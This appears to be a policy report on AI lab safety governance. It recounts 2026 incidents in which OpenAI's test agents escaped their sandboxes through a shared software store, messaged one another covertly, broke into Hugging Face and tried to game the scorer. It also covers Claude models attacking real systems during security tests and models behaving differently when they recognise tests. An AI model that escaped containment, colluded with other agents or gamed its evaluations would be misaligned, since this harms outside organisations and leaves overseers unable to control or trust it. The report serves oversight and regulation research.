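At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses what new models can do and whether their safeguards are adequate, and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

Anthropic's plans in 2025 called for taking high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company, and they choose some of its directors. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the right to receive regular briefings, request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. These powers help the trust find out what is happening, but they don't let it order a halt.

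Both companies designed these bodies mainly for large decisions, such as whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers released models, but internal ones only in some cases. The most important decision of the summer of 2026 fell to the staff on call one Saturday in June and concerned a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

### What OpenAI was testing in July 2026

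Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that can use software tools and take many steps without a person directing each one. DOE's five functions, from defining the work to learning from it, help show where OpenAI's precautions failed.

The work was a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that it wanted to measure the most its models could do. It therefore switched off safeguards used in the customer versions and let some agents work much longer than its products allow. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more persistent internal research model, and the internal model caused most of the damage.

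OpenAI had not made sure that all the tasks were possible. The test's creators had warned that some might not be, and 198 of the 898 had not been solved by any model. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. OpenAI could have removed them, but it would have lost some information, because a task that no model has solved may be possible but very hard.

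OpenAI had anticipated that an agent might try to reach the internet without permission and that staff might not see what it was doing. But it had not prepared for agents in separate tests to share what they learned, and it underestimated how easily they could find unknown flaws in the software that supported the test.

OpenAI's training records contained evidence of both dangers. Staff who reviewed them after the incident found that the research model had increasingly probed its surroundings during part of its training, and had sometimes earned rewards for it. In some training runs, agents had also learned to leave messages for one another in places not meant for communication. At the time, OpenAI did not monitor all training and testing that involved tools.

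### The barriers and the warnings

Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct connection to the internet. The agents got the software packages they needed from a shared internal store. The access they had been given for this also let them leave messages for one another in the store, and they could reach the internet by exploiting flaws in it. Because all the sandboxes depended on the same store, they were not independent barriers.

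Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent exchanging messages through the store. Several clearer warnings followed.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected suspicious activity inside the research network | Traced it to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
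| 5 July | The store had crashed, and agents had gained administrator control of it | Took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known flaws, then resumed security tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in by an unidentified AI agent | Asked Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data were affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Stopped ExploitGym, and connected it to the break-in the next day |

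The restart on 7 July was probably the best chance to prevent the break-in. OpenAI's staff had repaired the store, but the incident-response leaders did not understand how significant the agents' messages were. Nobody had established why the agents attacked the store or whether they would do it again. By 8 July the agents had found new ways to communicate and to reach the internet. Reviewers from outside the project, as in a DOE readiness review, might have asked what had changed about the agents as well as the store.

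Hugging Face detected and contained the attack itself. It reported the attack to law enforcement before anyone knew whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, the day after it connected its agents to the attack. In its report, it acknowledged that some early signs could have led it to respond sooner.

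Stopping the research model also took time. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work with its family of models, but on 29 July they found another version and had to shut that down too.

### What METR could investigate

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

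The two investigations explain the attack differently. OpenAI described the agents as trying to cheat by finding the answers. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. According to METR, agents could already produce the required answers within hours, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

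This disagreement matters for prevention. If the agents were trying to get the answers, OpenAI could make such attempts less likely by hiding the answers better. That would do little to stop agents that try to tamper with the scoring. METR also found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the records it examined, though only in small experiments.

OpenAI was unusually open with the investigators. It invited them back twice and gave them more than a thousand unedited records of the agents' work. But it set the period they could examine and kept the right to remove non-public information from their report. The seven questions the two sides agreed on did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident or its plans to prevent another. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that it had weighed the risk of discouraging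 companies from inviting investigators in future.

A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a forum post of the report, blamed OpenAI for the restrictions and wanted investigators to have the kind of access and independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR itself has called for investigations that trace such behaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months. In its six days at OpenAI, it learned a good deal about what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

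### OpenAI's August pause

After the incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using tools with internet access in its research systems. It then decided case by case which work could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful results) on the latest models it intended to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

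OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August it determined that its next model, Astra, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help, a capability its internal policy classed as "Critical". The policy still committed OpenAI to pausing development at this threshold, the kind of promise Anthropic had dropped. OpenAI told the White House about the delay voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

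OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new requirements in general terms. Risky work needs stronger isolation, and no single failure should open a route to the internet. A monitoring system must cover training and tests that involve tools. It uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored work uses to run the models. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

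Under this rule, uncertainty is a reason to stop, whereas on 27 June the on-call staff had let the test continue. OpenAI also promised to make clear who decides whether to pause work, isolate systems or approve a restart. DOE's contractors must settle such responsibilities in writing before work starts.

OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer. Meanwhile, it trained smaller models, tested its safeguards and collected more evidence that its models would behave as intended. This is a sensible way to work up to a large experiment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place.

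OpenAI published the kinds of safeguards it required, but not what results would have been good enough for it to restart. It named no one outside the company who had judged whether it was ready. It did publish results from tests based on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, in which GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to reach forbidden targets 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also calculated that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

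These results are encouraging, but OpenAI designed the tests after learning what had gone wrong. Anthropic got less reassuring results when it tested new monitors on its own past incidents. One monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning after the event, missed the most serious case because the model's reasoning led it to treat the targets as not real.

### The September pause

By 25 September OpenAI had paused again. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in training bypassed a network control and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

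This happened less than a month after OpenAI restarted its largest run under the new requirements. The consequences seem to have been minor, and OpenAI stopped the affected run much sooner than it had stopped ExploitGym. But an agent had again crossed a boundary that OpenAI had just strengthened. OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press, so the company both sets the standard for resuming and decides when to resume.

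### Anthropic's halted tests and training

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own security tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. An outside partner had built the tests and mistakenly left the internet connection open, although Claude had been told it had no internet access. In one incident, a model published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. In another, a model attacked a real company that had the same name as the test's fictional target, and deleted records.

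Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company stopped outside security tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. For several weeks it also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings where models practise tasks. It disclosed these pauses on 31 August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that on 14 August Anthropic had said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its new risk report. Part of its training was probably on hold at the time. The two statements may be consistent, since Anthropic had not stopped all work on those models, but the public got an incomplete picture.

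Anthropic was more specific than OpenAI about what had to change before security tests could resume. Its partners must:

- check before every test that the environment has no unintended internet access;
- have the model look for ways out of the sandbox under close supervision before the real test begins;
- confirm that each task is possible;
- tell the model which systems it may and may not touch;
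- monitor it continuously and end the test if it goes beyond those limits.

The third requirement addresses one of the main problems at OpenAI. In its own security tests, Anthropic added software that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Most of the paused training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring. Anthropic itself decided when each part was ready.

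Anthropic's most thorough restart followed a freeze in April, when it stopped changing its training environments for about a month because it was creating them faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use, including impossible tasks and rewards for cheating. Anthropic had to recertify each repaired environment before using it again, much as PF-4 at Los Alamos restarted one operation at a time. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings about faulty environments as false alarms, and those environments stayed in training too long.

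To test whether faulty environments could cause serious misbehaviour, Anthropic also deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. It had not misbehaved to the same degree before this training. The result supports checking training environments as well as strengthening sandboxes, though Anthropic did not claim that cheating was the only cause of its incidents.

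### Disclosure and its corrections

Anthropic at first described its three incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly called the internet a simulation in its written reasoning. In a later assessment, Anthropic found that the models had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. It admitted that it had drawn overly strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from what Claude wrote.

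Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. An early report that is partly wrong is still useful if the company corrects it. DOE's reporting rules allowed for this by requiring quick notice of a serious event and a fuller report later. But Anthropic found the January incident only after seven months, while gathering records for METR.

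METR agreed to investigate all four incidents for eight weeks, a period that it and Anthropic could extend. Anthropic gave METR access to records from outside the period of the incidents and allowed employees to share confidential information. These terms were better than those METR had at OpenAI. However, Anthropic had already resumed its security tests and most of its training, so METR's findings could not affect the decision to restart.

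### Safety cases for training runs

An AI company could instead be required to justify the work before it begins. One way to do this is with a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea beyond deploying models to developing them, which includes training.

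If OpenAI had needed a safety case to resume ExploitGym on 7 July, it might have claimed that no agent could harm anyone outside the test because the agents had no internet access, the software store was secure and staff would stop the test if anything went wrong. A reviewer who saw only this written argument might have accepted it, without knowing that the events of May and June gave grounds to challenge all three reasons.

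A safety case for a large training run is harder to write because nobody knows exactly what the finished model will be able to do. Results from smaller runs help, but Anthropic's checks before release had not shown that its models would behave as badly as they did in the incidents. The safety case would therefore have to rely heavily on containment and monitoring, both of which failed in 2026. Reviewers would also have to allow for the chance that the argument itself was wrong, as Ord and colleagues recommended for colliders.

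### Outside evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies embed outside evaluators. Anthropic committed to doing so, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

Embedded evaluators could work like DOE's facility representatives. An evaluator at OpenAI on 27 June might have questioned the decision to let the test continue, weeks before METR arrived to reconstruct events. But the evaluator would have needed to see the alert when it came in and know whom to call. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has a legal right to information and still struggled to get it in 2026. An evaluator whose access depends on a company's voluntary pledge could lose it more easily, particularly after criticising a restart that the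 company wanted.

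## Research laboratory, bank or utility: which model fits an AI company

Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators in September 2026. Banks and nuclear power stations have had a similar arrangement for decades, with government staff working on site. Regulators in both industries can also stop a company's work, which is a good reason to consider these industries as models for AI.

### How a bank manages risk

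In the three lines model, the lenders and traders in the first line are responsible for the risks they take. The risk department, the second line, advises them and challenges their decisions. The internal auditors, the third line, report directly to the board, because part-time directors would otherwise know only what the executives chose to tell them.

Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, traces the model to around 2000 and notes that it spread after the 2007–2008 financial crisis. In a 2021 survey of audit chiefs in three European countries, 96% of financial institutions used it. But he found no good study of whether it reduces risk. Critics say that the risk department may see only what the first line shows it, and that no one really takes responsibility when several people are in charge.

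Banks use mathematical models to price loans and estimate losses. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the main American guidance on these models, replaced the 2011 version on 17 April 2026. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends "effective challenge" by experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing to get it changed. They normally examine the design before the bank uses the model, then compare its estimates with actual results. A bank that urgently needs a model may use it before validating it, but should limit its use or watch it more closely.

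Banks don't have to follow the guidance, although supervisors can still act if poor model management makes a bank unsafe. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the Federal Reserve calls "novel and rapidly evolving", so an AI company that copied it would be applying it to systems the regulators left out.

A bank must also hold capital, which absorbs losses before depositors lose money. Suppose a bank has 1,000 loans of $100,000 each, 2% of borrowers default in a normal year, and the bank loses 40% of each defaulted loan. Its expected loss is 1,000 × $100,000 × 0.02 × 0.4, or $800,000, which it can recover through the interest it charges. If 10% default in a bad year, it loses $4 million and needs capital to cover the other $3.2 million. The bank can make this calculation because it has records of thousands of earlier loans.

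Supervisors work inside the largest American banks and can restrict their business, but they don't always prevent large losses or failures. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades made in London. The bank had recently adopted a model that relied on a faulty spreadsheet and roughly halved its estimate of the risk. Its own reviewers had approved the model, and dozens of federal examiners were working at the bank. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed in 2023. As at Y-12, officials knew about problems but did not make the company fix them in time.

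### How a nuclear utility manages risk

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses a particular reactor design at a particular site. The licence sets limits on how the plant may run and lists equipment that must work. If an emergency pump fails, for example, the operators may have 72 hours to repair it before they must begin shutting down the reactor, even if nobody has shown that the reactor has become dangerous. The utility can make minor changes on its own, but it needs the commission's approval for changes that could significantly affect the accidents analysed in its licence application.

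After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, watch the operators at work and grade the plant. INPO shares the grade with the utility's chief executive but not with the public. A poor grade can raise the plant's insurance costs. Utilities cooperate partly because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

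Peer inspection was not enough at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania that INPO had criticised for years. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered it to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO issued another harsh review early the next year, and the utility's two top executives soon left. INPO's criticism had much more effect once the regulator had closed the plant.

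The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, is the closest thing AI companies have to INPO, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). The forum supports safety research and has an agreement on sharing information, but few details of how the sharing works are public. It doesn't appear to send teams to inspect its members. Such inspections would be harder for AI companies than for utilities, because most utilities don't compete for the same customers and have less to lose by letting each other's engineers in.

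### The same six tests

The table compares how the three kinds of organisation deal with problems that AI companies also face.

| Test | Research laboratory | Bank | Nuclear utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown outcomes | Normal. Staff limit what goes in and work up in steps | Manageable while the future resembles the past | Rare. Engineers analyse a fixed design before it runs |
| Pace of change | A new experiment can take days | A new product or model can take months | A new plant can take ten years |
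| Loss history | Many minor injuries, few disasters | Long for ordinary losses, short for crises | About 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, few severe accidents |
| Who holds the expertise | Mainly the researcher | Business staff, risk staff and supervisors | Operators, manufacturers, other utilities and the regulator |
| Independence of the overseer | Weak. DOE owns its laboratories, and universities inspect their own | Strong in law, but supervisors may defer to the bank | Strong, with peer inspectors as well as a regulator |
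| Power to stop work | Managers and DOE have it, but the independent Board does not | Supervisors can restrict a bank or have it closed | Fixed limits force a shutdown, and the regulator can order one |

An AI company most resembles a laboratory in that neither knows what its work will produce. The company may not discover a model's dangerous ability until after release, as Schuett points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). A bank can check its trading models against daily results, but an AI company can't check its estimates of catastrophic risk this way. If a bank's model accurately estimates the loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of trading days, the bank will exceed that loss about two or three times in 250 days. Under international rules, supervisors presume that the model is faulty if this happens ten times.

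Utilities can't learn much from past disasters either, but their engineers know the reactor's design and the physics behind it. They also have more time, since planning, licensing and building a reactor can take ten years or more, according to DailyAI. In 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months, but most AI models are surpassed by a newer model from the same company in even less time.

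Banking methods suit AI companies better where harm is common. A company with millions of users can count how often its model gives dangerous medical advice or helps with fraud, and check whether a new safeguard reduces the number. It could also set money aside to compensate victims. But money can't reverse a pandemic, and nobody has the loss records to calculate how much a company would need to set aside for one.

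Of the three models, the laboratory has the weakest independent oversight. Brookhaven's director chose the reviewers of his own collider, and DOE withheld documents from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. An AI company that copied only the laboratories' internal methods would have the same problem. AI companies could find inspectors who understand the work by using engineers from other companies, as INPO does with utilities, but they would need strict rules to protect trade secrets.

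The utility model has the clearest rules for stopping operations, but a regulator must be willing to use its power. In 2001, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio by the end of the year for an inspection. They then let it run for about six weeks past that deadline. The inspection found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

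AI companies should therefore plan their work as a laboratory does but have a regulator more like a utility's.

### Proposals for AI companies

In his 2022 article, Schuett assigns the first line of defense at an AI laboratory to research leads, with the head of research ultimately responsible. A risk team and the company's lawyers form the second line, and an internal audit team forms the third. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) divides the work similarly and calls for auditors to check whether the three lines are effective.

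The bank model resembles Integrated Safety Management (ISM) in that both make the people who direct the work responsible for its risks. The bank model's main addition is an auditor who works for the board.

In the later article, Schuett argues that a pause in development would cost so much that staff have a strong incentive to decide that their safeguards are adequate. Auditors could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to check whether the company is following its safety policy. They could also give worried employees someone to talk to outside their management chain. He acknowledges that audits slow the work down, that senior managers may win the auditors over, and that auditors may lack the skill to spot a bad practice.

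A competent auditor could have discovered before the summer of 2026 that OpenAI did not monitor all training and testing with tools. An auditor would have been less likely to understand why agents were leaving messages in a software store. Understanding that required reviewers who knew the models.

Other researchers start with regulation instead of the company's structure. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report, studied seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear, chemical and health care companies, and set out four options for AI:

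- Congress could require high-risk developers to meet security standards, with inspections, penalties and the power to suspend operations.
- The government could buy AI only from companies that meet its standards.
- The industry could run its own certification scheme and expel companies that fail.
- Companies could regulate themselves, with help from the government on matters such as threat intelligence and staff vetting.

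Mitch and colleagues judge that the first option would provide the most security and put the greatest burden on companies. They recommend choosing according to how dangerous AI seems. Their report is about protecting AI systems from theft, misuse and compromise, which is only part of safety, because a company could prevent all theft and still let its own AI agents break into someone else's systems.

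*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), an Oxford-led review, reports that researchers often disagree about the science, that AI companies' safety practices often conflict with established risk management, and that companies sometimes fail to apply even the methods people agree on. Most AI risk standards also predate today's general-purpose AI. So a company that appointed a chief risk officer and an audit team would still have no settled method for deciding how much risk is acceptable. The review doesn't recommend an organizational model for AI companies to follow.

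Some writers borrow from several fields. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes a review by Koessler and Schuett of risk assessment methods from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. Biosafety also provides a warning. The online essay *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard* asks whether staff at AI companies would follow a safety process, find ways around it or leave for a company with fewer rules. One suggestion in the discussion of the essay is to separate the rules that matter from those that mainly protect the institution from blame, because people learn to ignore both when they are mixed together. The scientists Evans and Silbey studied made a similar distinction themselves, wearing lab coats only when they thought it mattered.

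China already uses committees that resemble biosafety committees. Trial rules that took effect in December 2023 require companies, universities and institutes to set up an ethics review committee if their AI research involves sensitive ethical questions. A committee needs at least seven members, including some from outside the organisation. Outside experts must review certain projects again, such as highly automated decision systems that could endanger people's health or safety. This second review is useful because a company's own committee may hesitate to reject the company's most important project.

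In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines that the US government has taken over the development of AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. She doesn't argue for or against this. In her plan, Congress gives a board of technical experts the power to approve or refuse new training runs. Both technical staff and leaders can start an emergency pause, and the project needs a safety case before each new stage. Staff report at regular intervals, after each predetermined increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed ability. The threshold for reporting an ability is lower than the one for pausing, so leaders have time to respond.

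Her board would have binding authority, which the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board lacks. But the government would own the project and want it to succeed, as DOE does with its laboratories. She wants the board's decisions to be legally independent, but an administration racing a foreign rival could still appoint members who rarely refuse.

In *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, Poneman (2024) proposes that DOE support several private AI companies with its supercomputers and scientists while protecting each company's secrets. He points to Idaho National Laboratory, which helps private companies develop new reactors. His proposal mainly concerns access to DOE's resources. There seems to be no published proposal to apply ISM itself to AI companies, so the case for it rests on the laboratories' record and this report's own comparison with banks and utilities.

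### What the law requires

California's law on the most advanced AI models took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, follow them, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They must also assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and send the state a summary every three months, unless they agree another schedule with it. This is closer to DOE's reporting rules than to a licence, because the state doesn't approve a model before the company trains or releases it. Illinois has passed a law providing for audits of AI developers. These will be most useful if auditors can examine internal tests like ExploitGym as well as released models.

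*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that the European Union's AI Act gives developers of the most capable general-purpose models extra duties, regardless of what customers use the models for. These duties include assessing serious risks and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission can also require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, but this power is less useful against a dangerous experiment on an unreleased model in California.

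Several American proposals would go further. The *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), published in August by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have companies confidentially tell the federal government every quarter how far AI was automating their research, and report any important change within four business days. It would allow private examiners to help check companies, but only the government could impose binding penalties. A bipartisan bill that summer raised the possibility of the government shutting down dangerous AI systems, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*.

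The details of such laws will determine whether anyone can stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework that would make companies submit new models to a federal evaluator but would not let the evaluator block a release. A company could also go ahead if the evaluation was late, so it might benefit from the evaluator's lack of staff. The institute notes that with only about five leading developers, government assessments could be faster than building an industry of private assessors.

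### AI inside DOE's laboratories

DOE's laboratories already use models from the leading AI companies. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*. Congress gave DOE $150 million to develop scientific AI models with industry. CSIS warns that spies could target the partner with the weakest security to reach data from all the others.

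Contractors also use AI in safety management. *AI Whitepaper* (Jaekel, 2024) lists a tool at Argonne National Laboratory that drafts lessons from occurrence reports and another that finds past lessons for people planning new work. If the laboratories stop filing common occurrence reports, these tools will have less information to draw on.

ISM should cover an experiment at Los Alamos even if an AI model suggested it, because the scientist who runs it still has to analyse the hazards. But ISM doesn't cover the training and testing OpenAI does elsewhere, and it needs clearer rules for software that can act without a scientist at the bench. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends that institutions using AI to do research require a safety case, limit what the AI may do, and be able to suspend it immediately. It warns that a model that seems safe can become dangerous when someone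 connects it to laboratory equipment or purchasing systems.

### Different models for different activities

An AI company could manage training and internal use like a research laboratory, mass deployment like a utility, and company-wide risk like a bank. This is better than using one model for everything, but each model needs some changes.

The research model suits training and internal tests well. A project lead could set a safety envelope that limits computing power, the number of agents, the tools they may use and the systems they may reach. Reviewers from outside the project would have to approve any wider limits. But OpenAI's agents attacked another company during an internal test, so treating work as research can't justify exempting it from outside regulation. The comparison with a physical laboratory is also weaker for software that can copy itself or act on its own.

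A licence for a fixed design would be awkward for deployed models because companies update them often and customers keep finding new uses. The utility's rule about broken equipment would transfer more easily. For example, if the system that detects attempts to make biological weapons fails, the rule could require the company to restore it or suspend the service within a few hours. Hospitals and businesses that depend on the service would need a backup, such as an older model with working safeguards, just as an electricity grid needs reserve power when a reactor shuts down.

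Banks are most useful as a model for the company as a whole. A chief risk officer and internal auditors can notice that several projects depend on the same safeguard. The Federal Reserve asks banks to look for this kind of shared weakness among their models. OpenAI had such a weakness in the software store that served all the sandboxes, and a team responsible for only one test could easily have missed it.

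The same model can go from an experiment to employees' daily work and then to millions of customers within weeks. If a different team manages risk at each stage, each may assume that another has checked the model, as happened with DOE's separate safety programmes before ISM. One senior manager should remain responsible throughout, and a readiness review should come before the model gets new tools or a much larger group of users. An outside regulator should be able to inspect and stop the work at every stage.

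Under this arrangement, OpenAI would have had to stop ExploitGym once its staff traced the suspicious activity of 27 June to agents acting outside their approved limits.

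## Where the comparison with physical laboratories breaks down

An AI company can limit what its agents can access during a test, but it can't measure their capabilities the way a technician weighs plutonium. Laboratory safety also assumes that the hazard stays in one place, that the people nearest to it face the most risk, and that a human scientist leads the work. These assumptions are less reliable in an AI company, though some are also less reliable in laboratories than they seem.

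### Abilities that nobody can weigh

Staff in a plutonium building can weigh the metal, and analysts can work out how much harm that amount could do. An AI company can measure the computing power used to train a model, but this predicts dangerous abilities only roughly, so the company has to test for them.

Tests can easily miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks. Testers who give it 1,000 tasks have a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Yet a million customer tasks would produce about 100 dangerous acts. The testers would need about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing even one.

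Testers may also underestimate a model's ability because they haven't found the best way to bring it out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 judges that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. A criticality analyst would not approve the use of a glovebox with this much uncertainty about its contents.

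Physical laboratories also sometimes have to work with a hazard before they know how dangerous it is. Nobody knew how deadly Boston University's combined virus would be until the researchers infected mice with it. Biosafety committees therefore choose precautions for the worst plausible result, and an AI company can do the same by restricting a model's tools and network access until it has better evidence.

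AI agents can find flaws in their enclosure, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, whereas a capacitor doesn't search for gaps in its own. The safety envelope is still useful for AI, but it needs several barriers that don't share a weak point.

### Models that recognise tests

Plutonium gives off the same radiation whether or not anyone is measuring it, but AI models often recognise that they are being tested (evaluation awareness), and some then behave differently. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warned that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release.

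In September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed awareness of being tested in about 13% of an automated audit, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to this awareness, the model sometimes misbehaved more, but it still did at least as well as earlier Claude models. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reported that Chinese models such as Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also recognise tests.

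Several researchers have tried to measure how much this matters. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models responded to warnings in a test and in similar real work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports the figures from that study. At Anthropic, an automated investigator looked inside models for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results.

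Two other experiments changed what the models were told. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) told two Claude models that a test measured their behaviour. *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* (Fadelli) describes an Indian study in which researchers sometimes told ten models, many of them old, that their answers might be monitored.

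| Measure | Models | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that mentions being tested | Six OpenAI models | 57.0–83.7% of test cases, 4.6–23.5% of real use | Infobae |
| Success in heeding warnings | The same six | 10.2–37.4 percentage points lower in the test than in real use | Infobae |
| Internal signs that test awareness shaped a choice | Claude Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 | 43%, 36%, 35% and 32% of audit records | cheema |
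| Cheating, before and after the added information | Claude Fable 5.2 | 34%, then 7% | peralice |
| The same | Claude Fable 5.1 | 57%, then 53% | peralice |
| Following a rule | Ten models | About 5–50 points higher when answers might be monitored | Fadelli |

Surprisingly, the OpenAI models behaved worse in the test than in real use. Their guess about the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than knowing it was a test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about heeding warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions.

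Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference to the results, but telling it the test's purpose shifted them substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. The researchers could match test cases to real ones only approximately, but their results suggest that a test can make a model look worse than it is as well as better.

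cheema complains that Anthropic reports how often test awareness shapes a choice but says little about whether the model then behaves better or worse. This makes one of Anthropic's most encouraging results hard to interpret. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, against 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model.

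The fall in Fable 5.2's cheating suggests that part of this improvement may come from recognising the test, though peralice spent only a couple of days on the experiment and calls it very tentative. Recognition probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because Opus 5.5 scored 3.3% in the same sandbox, almost as good as Mythos 5.2, and showed less sign of test awareness in Anthropic's audits.

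People in laboratories respond to observation too, like the scientists who cleared their shelves only for the yearly inspection. Unannounced visits are one remedy.

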